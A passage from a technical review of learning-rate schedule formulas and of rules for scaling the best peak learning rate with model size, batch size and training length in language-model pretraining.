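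The formula also fails badly when used to search for the best schedule. Combining many small drops in the rate into one drop at their average date leaves S₁ unchanged and raises S₂, because the benefit of a drop grows more slowly as the drop ages. The formula's best schedule is therefore a constant rate followed by a single cut to zero. With the constants above and a 60,000-step run, the cut comes about 4,300 steps before the end. The weights cannot change after the cut, but the formula predicts that the loss will fall by another 0.08.

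### The multi-power law

Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*, fixed this problem by measuring the age of a drop in summed learning rate instead of steps. Their formula is

L(t) = L₀ + A·S₁^−α − B·Σ_k (η_{k−1} − η_k)·G(η_k^−γ·S_k)

G(x) = 1 − (Cx + 1)^−β

where S_k is the sum of the learning rates from step k to the present. Each drop in the learning rate eventually lowers the loss by B times its size, and G gives the fraction of that benefit the model has received so far. If the learning rate is zero, S_k stops growing and so does the benefit.

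They built the formula up from simple schedules. First they trained at a rate of 0.0003 for 8,000 steps, switched to a lower rate, and compared the loss with that of a constant-rate run at the same summed learning rate. In one example the gap in loss grew from zero to about 0.09 and then levelled off. A power law fitted this growth better than the exponential that the annealing law implies, because the loss kept improving slowly long after the switch. The gap's final size was roughly proportional to the drop in the learning rate. Schedules with several drops behaved like a series of single drops, each with nearly the same constants, so the formula sums one term per step.

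Luo and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds for SGD on a high-dimensional quadratic loss if the curvatures and the noise follow power laws. The proof does not produce the factor η_k^−γ. They suspect that this factor reflects how sharpness changes with the learning rate, which a quadratic loss cannot capture because its curvature is fixed.

They fitted the formula to three runs for each model size: a 24,000-step run at a constant rate, a 24,000-step cosine run, and a 16,000-step run with one drop to 30% of the peak rate. They tested it on 72,000-step constant and cosine runs, runs with two kinds of WSD schedule, and runs with a single drop to 10% or 60% of the peak. The table gives the mean absolute error in the loss.

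| Model size | Annealing law | Multi-power law |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.0047 | 0.0039 |
| 100 million | 0.0068 | 0.0038 |
| 400 million | 0.0071 | 0.0053 |

The multi-power law has seven constants to fit, compared with four for the annealing law, but it is more accurate at every model size. Its errors are still several times the variation between random seeds, which was about 0.001 for the smallest model. Luo and colleagues also predicted the final loss of a 128,000-step cosine run of the 400-million-parameter model. Their formula, fitted to two 24,000-step runs, had less than a third of the error of an ordinary scaling law fitted to six cosine runs of about 15,000 to 72,000 steps. The two runs used about a fifth as much compute as the six.

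Both formulas assume a fixed peak learning rate. When Luo and colleagues refitted theirs at higher peaks, R² on the 25-million-parameter model fell from 0.9975 at a peak of 0.0003 to 0.9940 at 0.0006. So a researcher can use these formulas to correct for runs whose learning rate had not finished decaying, but not to estimate the loss those runs would have reached with a better-tuned peak.

The multi-power law gives a sensible answer when used to design a schedule. Luo and colleagues minimised the predicted final loss over all schedules that start at 0.0003 and never rise. The result stays at the peak for most of the run and then falls roughly as

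η ≈ η_max · (1 − τ)^1.5

where τ is the fraction of the decay completed. Halfway through the decay the rate is at 35% of its peak, between linear (50%) and 1-sqrt (29%). In real runs this schedule ended more than 0.02 below cosine. It also beat WSD schedules whose decay length they had tuned, and those WSD runs did not catch up when they ended near zero. None of the runs used in the fit had a WSD shape, so this is good evidence that the formula describes something real about decay and is not just a flexible curve.

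### The functional scaling law

Li, Chen and colleagues started from theory instead. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) studies SGD on a model that is linear in a set of fixed features, and derives a formula with separate terms for progress and noise. Leaving out the term for model size, it is

L_k = L_∞ + S(t_k) + Σ_j K(t_k − t_j)·η_j²

where t_k is the summed learning rate up to step k. S is the part of the loss that training has not yet removed, and falls roughly as a power of t. Each step adds noise in proportion to η², and the "forgetting kernel" K gives the fraction of it that survives later training.

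The simplest case is a quadratic loss, where noise added at one step fades as e^(−2λt) in a direction with curvature λ. The noise therefore fades quickly in steep directions and slowly in flat ones. Summed over many directions, these exponentials can produce a power law. A high learning rate adds more noise at each step, but it also advances t faster, so earlier noise fades in fewer steps.

This formula adds up the noise from every step, whereas the two earlier ones add up the benefit from every drop in the learning rate. Batch size is easy to include because a larger batch adds less noise. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules in LLM Pre-training* (Wang, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes how Li and colleagues tested a practical version with seven constants. They fitted it to an "8-1-1" schedule, which holds the rate constant for 80% of the run and then lowers it in two stages, each lasting 10% of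 the run. They then predicted WSD and cosine runs without refitting.

Wang and colleagues did much the same with a formula that uses the ratio of batch size to learning rate. They fitted it to one 8-1-1 run of a 300-million-parameter model, and it closely matched the loss of a WSD run. K falls as a power of the summed learning rate in this formula, and the fitted exponent was between 0.95 and 1.02 on three text datasets. These runs used plain SGD, so models trained with AdamW may not have the same exponent.

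The exponent of K determines the best schedule. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws* (2026) divides the problem into how much summed learning rate to accumulate and how to spread it over the run. For a fixed total and a fixed batch size, minimising the noise term gives a rate of roughly

η ∝ (1 + R)^(q/2)

where R is the summed learning rate still to come and q is the exponent of K. This assumes that the noise added by a step of given size stays the same throughout. If q = 1, the rate is proportional to the square root of R. Linear decay has exactly this property, because with n steps left the rate is proportional to n and the remaining sum to n². An exponent of 1.2 would instead give the (1 − τ)^1.5 shape that Luo and colleagues found.

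If training becomes unstable above some learning rate, the best schedule stays at that rate until the curve falls below it, then follows the curve down. This is a WSD schedule, so linear decay and WSD can both be optimal under the same formula, depending on whether the peak learning rate is free or fixed.

### A bound from convex optimisation

The fourth approach involves no fitting to language models at all. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* uses an upper bound on the excess loss of SGD on any convex function. Let R now be the distance from the starting weights to the minimum and G a limit on the typical size of the gradient. Write H_k for the sum of the learning rates from step k to the final step T, and Q_k for the sum of their squares. The bound is

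excess loss ≤ R²/(2H₁) + (G²/2)·[ Q₁/H₁ + Σ_k η_k·Q_k/(H_k·H_{k+1}) ]

with k running from 1 to T − 1. The first term falls as the summed learning rate grows. The terms in brackets limit the effect of noise, and they penalise large steps near the end, when H_{k+1} is small because little training remains.

The table gives the size of the bound for a 100,000-step run. It uses each schedule's best peak learning rate and omits small terms that vanish in long runs.

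| Schedule | Bound, in units of RG/√T |
|---|---|
| Constant | 3.62 |
| WSD, linear decay over the last fifth | 2.16 |
| Linear decay over the whole run | 2.00 |

The bound for a constant schedule has an extra factor that grows with log T, and a final decay removes it. Linear decay does best, and no method can improve on its worst-case rate of convergence. The measured gap of 0.0125 between linear decay and WSD agrees with this ranking, but the bound cannot predict the gap's size because nobody knows R and G for a language model.

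A theory of convex functions works here partly because its bound applies to the final weights. The more common bounds apply to the best or average weights during training, and their curves look nothing like real loss curves. The bound shows the sharp drop during a WSD decay only if gradients stay large throughout, which is realistic for language models because each batch remains noisy even near a minimum. The drop also appears in calculated worst cases and in SGD on a simple convex problem, so it is not an artifact of a loose upper bound.

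Belloni and colleagues found that the downhill direction usually points partly towards the final weights, which is another part of the explanation. Even so, the theorem covers SGD, while the loss curves it resembles came from AdamW.

The bound also helps explain why the fitted formulas predict that late decay is best. With a fixed and fairly low peak, the schedule that minimises the bound decays over only part of the run, and real runs show the same pattern. Decay over the whole run is best once the peak is tuned. Tissue and colleagues and Luo and colleagues used fixed peaks of 0.0002 and 0.0003, so the long constant phase they favour may not be best at higher peaks. The peak that minimises the bound also falls as the run gets longer, which affects any law fitted across training lengths.

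### One loss curve for many model sizes

Each of these formulas describes a single model size unless it includes a term for size. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the loss curves of models of different sizes can have the same shape. They trained transformers with about 10 to 80 million parameters, each on the compute-optimal number of tokens for its size. They then subtracted the irreducible loss from each curve and divided the result by its final value, so that every curve ended at 1. When plotted against the fraction of the run completed, the curves overlapped almost exactly.

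For a constant learning rate, this follows from the usual scaling law. Choose units so that

L = L₀ + t^−μ + p^−ν

where t is the number of tokens and p the number of parameters. The best use of compute requires μt^−μ = νp^−ν, so the two penalties keep the same ratio at every size. After a fraction x of the run, the rescaled loss is

(r·x^−μ + 1)/(r + 1), with r = ν/μ

and the model size has dropped out. If the training lengths grow faster or slower than the optimum, p does not cancel and the curves separate.

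The rescaled loss curves of different model sizes matched more closely when the learning rate decayed to zero. For up to the last half of training, they differed by less than repeated runs of one model with different random seeds. Dividing each curve by its own final loss cancels noise from earlier steps that still affects the final loss. The remaining noise comes from later steps, and decay makes those steps small.

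Qiu and colleagues explain the effect of the schedule with a simpler noise model than the formulas above. They compare two runs at the same summed learning rate and predict

L′ ≈ L + a·(η′ − η)·Tr(Σ′)

where η and η′ are the current learning rates and Tr(Σ′) is the measured variance of the gradient in the second run, adjusted for the optimiser. For a quadratic loss a would be 1/4, which is the noise floor from the earlier example when the learning rate is small. A single value of 0.21 gave good predictions for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. The model needs no memory term, but someone has to measure the gradient noise, so it is less useful for predicting a run before it happens.

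The match between rescaled loss curves is useful for tuning because a badly scaled learning rate can break it. In a test with simple feed-forward networks, Qiu and colleagues replaced a rule that adjusts the learning rate to the network's width with one rate for all widths. The rescaled curves separated, even at small sizes where the final losses were almost identical. A researcher could therefore notice a badly scaled learning rate before it affects the losses used in a fit. The evidence comes from small models trained on generated images, chess games and an artificial regression task, and the match may not be as tight for large models trained on ordinary text.

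### Equal sums with different losses

Kaplan and colleagues thought the summed learning rate mattered more than the schedule's shape, and every fitted formula above uses that sum as its measure of progress. Wang and colleagues tested whether the sum alone determines the loss. They trained a 30-million-parameter model with plain SGD for 196,608 steps at a constant rate, then started eleven runs from the resulting model with the same batch size and data order. The learning rate stayed constant in one run and fell at different speeds in the others. All eleven runs ended at the same summed learning rate.

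The final loss was lower when the learning rate fell faster, and so the ratio of batch size to learning rate grew faster, although the improvement became smaller at the fastest decays. The functional scaling law predicts this, because many small steps average out more noise than a few large ones that cover the same distance.

However, the runs also used very different amounts of text. Going by the schedules, the constant run needed about 14,000 further steps and the fastest decay about 1.15 million, or 80 times as many. The experiment shows that summed learning rate alone does not determine the loss, but it does not compare schedules with equal amounts of training. It also used only one random seed.

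In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues did hold the amount of text equal. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on the last 1.3 billion tokens of a run in two ways, either lowering the learning rate or raising the batch size, so that the ratio of batch size to learning rate (B/η) followed the same path in both. With plain SGD, the two loss curves nearly coincided when plotted against summed learning rate.

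With Muon, the curves instead coincided when the runs had the same B/η² and were plotted against the sum of the squared learning rates. Making the batch 16 times larger then has the same effect as cutting the learning rate fourfold. This fits the square-root relation that Dremov and colleagues found for AdamW better than the proportional relation of Zhou and colleagues. It also suggests that optimisers that normalise their steps need a different rule from SGD.

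### The effective learning rate

The learning rate may also be the wrong quantity to put into these formulas. A step of a given length changes the direction of a short weight vector more than it changes the direction of a long one, and normalisation layers make a transformer's output depend mostly on the direction of its weights. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore use an effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the norm of the weight matrix it acts on.

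To test it, they trained a 124-million-parameter model four times with the same WSD schedule for the effective rate. In one run the ordinary learning rate also followed WSD. In the other three it rose, fell or oscillated, and the researchers rescaled the weights at every step to keep the effective rate on the WSD schedule. The loss curves of these three runs differed from that of the first by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average. Across 26 such comparisons, which covered several architectures, datasets and optimisers and models of up to 1 billion parameters, the median difference was 0.0025 and none exceeded 0.005. Changing only the random seed in the 124-million-parameter setup produced differences of 0.011 to 0.016.

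Weight decay affects the loss in largely the same way. Without it, the weights grow during training, so the effective learning rate falls faster than the schedule prescribes. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a weight-decay coefficient of 0.1 and another with none, and the two loss curves differed clearly. When they adjusted the second model's learning rate so that its effective rate matched the first's, its loss followed the first model's throughout training, differing by 0.0048 on average.

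This explains why Hoffmann and colleagues and others had seen runs with weight decay have a higher loss than runs without it for most of training, but a lower loss at the end. Weight decay keeps the effective learning rate high, which speeds up progress but adds noise that hides the progress until the learning rate falls.

Liu and colleagues then put both quantities into the functional scaling law. They fitted it to four runs, some with weight decay and some without, and tested it on four others. They also tested it on two runs with Hyperball, a method that holds the norm of each weight matrix fixed. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the loss.

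| Runs | Using the learning rate | Using the effective learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Used in the fit | 0.0183 | 0.0131 |
| New schedules | 0.0239 | 0.0133 |
| Hyperball | 0.2508 | 0.0212 |

The law predicts Hyperball's loss too poorly to be useful when it uses the ordinary learning rate. Using the effective rate instead makes the error about 12 times smaller, and the law then transfers to Hyperball even though the fit included no Hyperball runs. There were only two Hyperball runs to test it on, but the difference is far too large to come from random variation.

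How closely the runs match depends on details of the model, and nobody has fully explained why. Removing the normalisation of attention queries and keys raised the average difference from 0.0023 to 0.0052. Holding the adjustable scales in the remaining normalisation layers constant as well raised it to 0.0184, even though this should make the output depend less on the size of the weights. The result concerns only the loss, so two models with the same loss curve could still differ on downstream tasks.

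Tissue et al. and Luo et al. both kept weight decay at 0.1 in their main experiments. The weight norms may therefore have followed similar paths in the runs they compared, which would explain why the ordinary learning rate worked well enough in their formulas. A formula of this kind fitted at one weight-decay setting is likely to have larger errors at another.

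## How the best learning rate changes with model size and training length

The formulas above lose accuracy at peak learning rates other than the one used to fit them, so developers need another way to find a good peak. Testing several peaks on the full-size model takes too much compute, because each test is a complete run. Developers therefore find the best peak for small models or short runs and extrapolate, which works only if the best peak changes predictably with model size and training length.

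### The loss curve and its minimum

If a model is trained for a fixed length at several peak learning rates, its final loss plotted against the logarithm of the peak rate forms a U-shaped curve. The loss is high at low rates because the model makes too little progress, and at high rates because too much noise remains or training becomes unstable.

Bjorck, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizon*, measured these curves for models with 50 million to 2.7 billion parameters. For a 350-million-parameter model, they started with five peak learning rates, each double the last, from 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.2 × 10⁻³. They then added peaks halfway between the best one and its two neighbours, and repeated this around the new best. They fitted a parabola to the losses as a function of the logarithm of the learning rate (R² of at least 0.995) and took its lowest point as their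 estimate of the best peak.

Three of their runs are enough for a worked example. After 100 billion tokens, the loss was 2.9404 with a peak of 0.00015, 2.9199 with 0.0003 and 2.9136 with 0.0006. The parabola through these points is

L ≈ 2.9136 + 0.0070 · (log₂(η/0.00058))²

so the best peak is about 0.00058. Repeating the runs with two other random seeds gave 0.00058 and 0.00055.

The same formula gives how much a wrong peak learning rate raises the loss. A peak that is 15% off raises it by only about 0.0003, which is less than the variation between seeds. A peak that is off by a factor of two raises it by 0.007, and a factor of four raises it by 0.028. The parabola gives the same increase whether the peak is too high or too low by a given factor, so it understates the risk of high peaks, which can make a run diverge. Two of the 800-billion-token runs diverged, and Bjorck and colleagues left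 them out of the fit.

### Larger models need lower learning rates

Kaplan and colleagues proposed an early rule for choosing the learning rate from the number of parameters N:

LR(N) = 0.003239 − 0.0001395 · ln N

The rule gives a learning rate of about 0.0013 for a model with a million parameters (ln N = 13.8) and about 0.00035 for one with a billion (ln N = 20.7). Each tenfold increase in size lowers the rate by 0.00032, so the rule gives 0.00003 at 10 billion parameters and reaches zero near 12 billion. For Beam, which has 501 billion parameters, it would give a negative learning rate, whereas the developers used a peak of 7.6 × 10⁻⁴.

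A power law avoids this problem because it multiplies the rate by a constant factor instead. Bjorck and colleagues fitted

η* = 0.0077 · N^−0.23 · D^−0.32

where η* is the best peak, N is in millions of parameters and D is in billions of tokens. A model ten times larger needs a peak about 41% lower if the training length stays the same. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found nearly the same exponents, −0.22 for model size and −0.35 for training length. They used mixture-of-experts models with 550 million to 3 billion parameters and kept the learning rate constant after warm-up. The agreement is encouraging because the architectures, schedules and batch sizes were all different.

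### Maximal update parametrisation

Another approach is to set up the model so that its best learning rate does not change with size. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived such a scheme, called maximal update parametrisation (µP).

A neuron adds up n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The initial weights are random, so their contributions partly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. AdamW then moves every weight by about the learning rate, η. Each move goes in the direction that lowers the loss for the inputs the neuron has just received, so the effects add up instead of cancelling, and one step changes the neuron's output by about ηn. Doubling the network's width therefore doubles this change unless η is halved.

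µP applies this reasoning to each type of layer. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, give the rules for AdamW. When the width grows by a factor m, the main changes are:

| Part of the model | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Hidden weight matrices | Divided by m | Divided by m |
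| Output layer | Divided by m² | Divided by m |

The developer tunes one base learning rate on a narrow model and reuses it on a wider one, adjusting the hidden matrices' learning rate for the change in width. When widening a model from 256 to 2,048 units, the developer divides the hidden matrices' learning rate by eight and leaves the embedding's unchanged.

Extending µP to deeper models is less settled. Each transformer layer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model makes more additions. The extensions therefore multiply each layer's output by L^−α, where L is the number of layers. Depth-µP uses α = ½ and also lowers the learning rate in proportion to 1/√L. CompleteP uses α = 1 and leaves the learning rate unchanged for most weights. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (Shigida, Hanin and Gromov, 2026) describes a disagreement about whether the best learning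 rate carries over to deeper models when α = ½. CompleteP's developers found that it did not, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that it carried over with both α = ½ and α = 1.

µP also depends on how closely the weight changes line up with the inputs. If they lined up perfectly, the learning rate would have to fall as 1/m, and if they were unrelated, as 1/√m. Shigida and colleagues measured this alignment in a transformer that keeps its weights and activations at fixed norms, and found it was only partial. A rule halfway between the two, with the rate falling as m^−0.75, transferred across widths somewhat better than µP did. The original version of that transformer had no such rule, and its best learning rate shifted as the model grew.

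µP also does not account for training length, which is a more practical limitation. Bjorck and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with µP on 25, 50 and 100 billion tokens, and the best peak learning rate still fell as the runs got longer. A rate tuned on a short run of a small model will therefore probably be too high for a long run of a large one.

µP did poorly in the largest of these comparisons. Zhou and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with 4 billion and 12 billion total parameters on 500 billion tokens, using either the rate from their fitted power law or a version of µP that they had extended to cover depth, weight decay and training length. The fitted rate gave better scores on English and Chinese benchmarks at both sizes. This may be partly because they took the training-length rule from Mlodozeniec and colleagues, who had tested it only with cosine schedules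 and warned that it might not suit others. Zhou and colleagues used a constant rate.

The two groups also disagree about whether different parts of a model need separately tuned learning rates. Zhou and colleagues tuned the rates of four groups of weights separately and gained almost nothing over a single global rate. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned settings separately for 13 types of module in a 50-million-parameter model, which then reached the same result 2.3 times faster than with the best global settings. When they transferred the settings to a model with over a billion parameters, the speed-up fell to about 1.3 times. They also tuned weight decay, initial weights and other settings, so the learning rate accounts for only part of this gain.

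### Longer runs need lower learning rates

The exponent of −0.32 for training length means that doubling the number of tokens lowers the best peak by about 20%. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports the same exponent for a very different optimiser, a variant of Muon that holds the norm of each weight matrix fixed. For a model with 208 million parameters, trained on 10.4 to 166.4 billion tokens, the fit was

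η* = 24.27 · T^−0.320

where T is the number of tokens. This gives about 0.015 for the shortest run and 0.006 for the longest, so 16 times as much text lowers the best rate by a factor of 2.4. When the researchers left out each point in turn and predicted it from the others, the average error was 1.5%.

HyperP, the method built on this fit, also includes rules for width and depth. With a learning rate tuned only on the smallest model, HyperP was 1.58 times as compute-efficient as a Muon baseline at 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The baseline used an extension of µP with no adjustment for training length. It also let its weight norms vary, so the learning-rate rule probably explains only part of the gain.

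In other experiments at a fixed batch size, the best learning rate fell more steeply with training length. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found an exponent of roughly −0.5 with AdamW and a cosine schedule. Filatov, Wang and colleagues (*Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, 2025) found −0.56 with a constant learning rate and Scion, an optimiser related to Muon. Li, Zheng and colleagues (*Predictable Scale*, 2025) found a positive exponent when the batch size also grows, meaning that longer runs then need higher peak learning rates.

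| Study | Optimiser and schedule | Batch size | Exponent for training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bjorck and colleagues | AdamW, cosine to 10% of peak | Fixed | −0.32 |
| Zhou and colleagues | AdamW, constant | Fixed | −0.35 |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | AdamW, cosine | Fixed | About −0.5 |
| Filatov and colleagues | Scion, constant | Fixed | −0.56 |
| Filatov and colleagues | Scion, constant | Grows as D^0.45 | −0.28 |
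| Li and colleagues | AdamW, cosine to 10⁻⁵ | Grows as D^0.57 | +0.31 |

### One half, one third or something else

A simple calculation shows where an exponent of one half comes from and why it might not hold for language models. Suppose a run of T steps at a constant rate η ends with an excess loss of

A/(ηT)^p + Bη

The first term is the progress still to be made, which shrinks as the summed learning rate ηT grows. The second is the noise floor. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives

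η* ∝ T^(−p/(1+p))

The convex bound described earlier has p = 1, so the best rate falls as 1/√T. Language models seem to progress more slowly than p = 1 implies. The annealing law of Tissue and colleagues had a fitted exponent of 0.55 for the summed learning rate, and putting p = 0.55 into the formula gives a best rate that falls as T^−0.35. Defazio's training curves, which fall as 1/√t, give an exponent of −0.33. From the shape of real loss curves, one would therefore expect an exponent of about −1/3, at least when the learning rate is constant.

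Learning-rate decay complicates this because it removes much of the noise that limits the peak rate. In *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*, Bordelon and Mori (2026) worked out the best schedule for SGD on a linear model whose features follow power laws. The exponent b describes how quickly the features shrink in size, and a describes how quickly their contribution to the answer shrinks. The best constant rate follows the formula above with p = (a − 1)/b.

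When the whole schedule was optimised, the best peak learning rate depended on whether a or b was larger. If a is larger, the best peak falls as T^(b/a − 1). If b is larger, the best peak stays at the stability limit however long the run is, and a final decay over a shrinking share of the run removes the noise. With a = 3.5 and b = 2, the best rate scales as T^(−0.56) when the rate is constant and T^(−0.43) under the best schedule. With a = 3.5 and b = 5, the corresponding powers are −0.33 and zero.

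Bordelon and Mori found both patterns in neural networks. The best peak learning rate stayed the same for longer runs in an image classifier if the rate decayed enough at the end, but it still shifted in GPT-2-style language models. A universal exponent therefore seems unlikely, even if the exponent for language models is often close to one third.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues reached one half by a different argument, which also covers batch size. When gradients are mostly noise, each AdamW step is a random move of length η plus a small systematic part. After K steps, the random moves add up to a distance of about η√K. They suggest keeping this distance fixed as runs get longer, so that η falls as 1/√K while the systematic part adds up to more and more. If the batch grows instead and the number of steps stays the same, η should not change at all. Their experiments agreed with both predictions.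 Together these give

η* ∝ √(B/D)

where B is the batch size and D the number of tokens. The argument does not prove that the random distance should stay fixed, so the support for the rule comes mainly from the experiments.

This rule explains much of the difference between the exponents of one half and one third when the batch size grows. Filatov and colleagues fitted η* ∝ B^0.62 · D^−0.56 to a 69-million-parameter model, and these exponents are close to the square roots in the rule. They then found that the best batch size grew as D^0.45. Substituting this for B gives an exponent on D of −0.56 + 0.62 × 0.45, or about −0.28.

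Bjorck and colleagues held batch size fixed, so it cannot explain their results. They also doubled the batch of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and the best peak learning rate rose by about the same factor at both training lengths. The effect of training length differed between models. For one of their smallest models, the best peak fell from 0.00154 at 25 billion tokens to 0.000606 at 100 billion, an exponent of −0.67. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the exponent was −0.30. The figure of one third therefore summarizes quite different slopes.

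The warm-up rule may also contribute to the measured fall in the best peak learning rate as runs get longer. Topollai and Choromanska showed that a fixed number of warm-up steps can make longer runs seem to need lower peaks. Zhou and colleagues warmed up for 1,000 steps in every run, Filatov and colleagues did not use warm-up, and Bjorck and colleagues used 1,000 steps or 1% of the run, whichever was longer. None of them tuned the warm-up separately for each peak, so their measured exponents may overstate the fall.

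### The Step Law

Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company StepFun, tried to settle the matter by brute force. They trained 3,700 models on about 100 trillion tokens in total, using nearly a million GPU hours, and varied the peak learning rate and the batch size together. For each combination of model size and training length, the losses formed a bowl with a broad flat bottom. They summarised the lowest points in the Step Law:

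η* = 1.79 · N^−0.713 · D^0.307
B* = 0.58 · D^0.571

where N and D are now plain numbers of parameters and tokens, and B* is the best batch size in tokens.

For a model with a billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the settings predicted by the Step Law gave a final loss 0.09% above the lowest found among 120 combinations. The rules from Kaplan and colleagues, Bjorck and colleagues, and DeepSeek (whose rule is based on compute) all gave losses about 0.9% above the lowest, while a rule from Porian and colleagues came within 0.4%. At a loss of 2.3, a 0.9% difference is about 0.02. The Step Law also came within 0.5% of the best loss for mixture-of-experts models and within 0.25% on three other mixtures of text, one of which was more than half code.

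The comparison somewhat favours the Step Law because it uses the schedule the law was fitted to. Li and colleagues let the learning rate fall to a fixed 10⁻⁵, whereas most earlier studies stopped at a tenth of the peak. With the older schedule, a higher peak also means a higher final rate, which leaves more noise. In a test on a billion-parameter model, switching to the older schedule lowered the best peak. Rules fitted to runs with that schedule therefore recommend peaks that are too low for schedules with a small final rate.

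The growing batch size may also account for some of the difference in exponents. If the best learning rate grows as the square root of the batch size, letting the batch grow as D^0.571 adds about 0.29 to the exponent for training length. That would raise Bjorck and colleagues' exponent from −0.32 to about −0.03, roughly halfway to the Step Law's +0.31. The final learning rate plausibly explains part of the rest, but Li and colleagues did not fit the law with both kinds of ending. Filatov and colleagues describe their exponent of −0.28 as consistent with the Step Law, but the two exponents have opposite signs.

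The two laws disagree less when the number of training tokens, D, grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N. The best peak learning rate then falls as N^−0.41 under the Step Law and N^−0.55 under the law of Bjorck and colleagues. The laws disagree more for smaller models trained on much more text, which many developers now choose to train.

Meta trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-1 on a trillion tokens with a peak learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Bjorck and colleagues ran shorter tests on the same architecture, with batches of about 4 million tokens, and predicted a best peak of 1.15 × 10⁻⁴. They concluded that Llama-1's rate was more than 2.5 times too high. The Step Law gives almost the same batch size, 4.1 million tokens, but a peak of about 8.5 × 10⁻⁴, which would make Llama-1's rate nearly three times too low.

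No published sweep at that scale shows which is right. Bjorck and colleagues do not say how much Llama-1's choice raised the loss. If the curve were as steep as for their 350-million-parameter model, a learning rate 2.6 times too high would raise the loss by about 0.013.

### Attempts to reproduce it

In the blog series *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lucas Lingle repeated the Step Law's method on his own models. His first fits gave a different exponent for training length, and he suspected that his learning rates were too widely spaced, so he started again with the finer spacing that Li and colleagues had used. He then tested his predictions on models with 4.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

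With the Llama architecture, the best learning rate in the large-scale test was 0.000244, and the forecast was off by more than a factor of four. Lingle then trained 1,456 small models with an architecture like Qwen 3's, which normalises attention queries and keys, and made weight decay independent of the learning rate. The forecast from these models was about 0.0004. In the test, the loss eventually began to rise at every learning rate tried except the lowest, about 0.0001, so the best rate was at most a quarter of the forecast.

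For an architecture like Gemma 3's, which has still more normalisation layers, the predicted best learning rate was 0.00101. Lingle estimated that this was about ten times too high, but he assumed the best rate was still about 0.0001 and did not measure it.

In most current models, each normalisation layer multiplies its output by scales that the model learns. When Lingle removed these scales, which the first version of the open model OLMo also omits, most of the error disappeared. He reports that later runs with 4.7 billion parameters confirmed the forecast. This suggests that the learned scales are a major cause of the error, although it does not explain how they shift the best learning rate.

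These forecasts also extrapolated much further, from small runs of at most about a billion tokens to a test with about a hundred times more. Over that range, an error of 0.3 in the exponent for training length is enough to make a forecast wrong by a factor of four. By contrast, Li and colleagues tested their law on a model only about twice as large as the next size down in their experiments. Their result shows that the law works near the range where they fitted it, but Lingle's results show that it may fail far outside that range on some architectures.

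The exponents also changed with the optimiser. When Lingle repeated the experiment with Muon, the best batch size grew as D^0.4 instead of D^0.6, and the learning-rate exponent for training length changed sign. He thinks the slower growth in batch size caused the sign change. But under the square-root rule, that slower growth would lower the exponent by only about 0.1, so it could explain the sign change only if the AdamW exponent was already close to zero.

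### Bends in the straight line

In *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the best learning rate follows a power law, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. They trained GPT-2-style models with 22 million to 707 million parameters on 5 to 100 billion tokens, with a WSD schedule and a fixed batch size. At larger scales, the best learning rate curved upwards, above the straight line through the smaller runs.

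The table gives the estimated extra compute that the largest model, at 100 billion tokens, would need when trained at the predicted learning rate to match the loss of a run at the best rate. Each column shows a different compute budget for the small-scale sweeps, as a share of the compute the same sweep would use at full scale.

| Extrapolation | 13% budget | 21% budget | 38% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
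| Learning rate, from shorter runs | 17.0% | 8.7% | 1.2% |
| Learning rate, from smaller models | – | 7.9% | 1.5% |
| Effective learning rate, from shorter runs | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Effective learning rate, from smaller models | – | 2.2% | 1.1% |

In the worst case, the predicted rate was about half the best one. The loss rose by only 0.0066, but recovering that took 17% more compute because the loss falls slowly at the end of a long run. Using more compute for the small-scale sweeps nearly eliminated the penalty, and so did extrapolating the effective learning rate instead.

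Yang and colleagues explain the bend by how weight norms respond to the learning rate. Updates make the weights grow, weight decay shrinks them, and after enough steps the norm settles at an equilibrium proportional to √η. The effective rate η/‖w‖ is then also proportional to √η. Before then, the norm depends mostly on the initial weights, so the effective rate is proportional to η.

Weight norms take about 1/(2ηλ) steps to reach equilibrium, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With λ = 0.1, that is 5,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 but about 328,000 at 0.000015. If the best effective rate falls with training length D as D^−q, the best ordinary rate falls as D^−2q in short runs, where it is high and the norms settle quickly, but only as D^−q in long runs, where it is low and the norms settle slowly. On a log-log plot, the line for the best ordinary rate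 therefore becomes less steep as runs get longer.

Two more experiments support this explanation. In the first, without weight decay, runs at different high learning rates ended up with the same effective rate and nearly the same loss, so the right-hand side of the U-shaped curve almost disappeared. In the second, Yang and colleagues used AdamH, a version of Adam that fixes the norms of the weights and updates, and the best learning rate followed a nearly perfect straight line.

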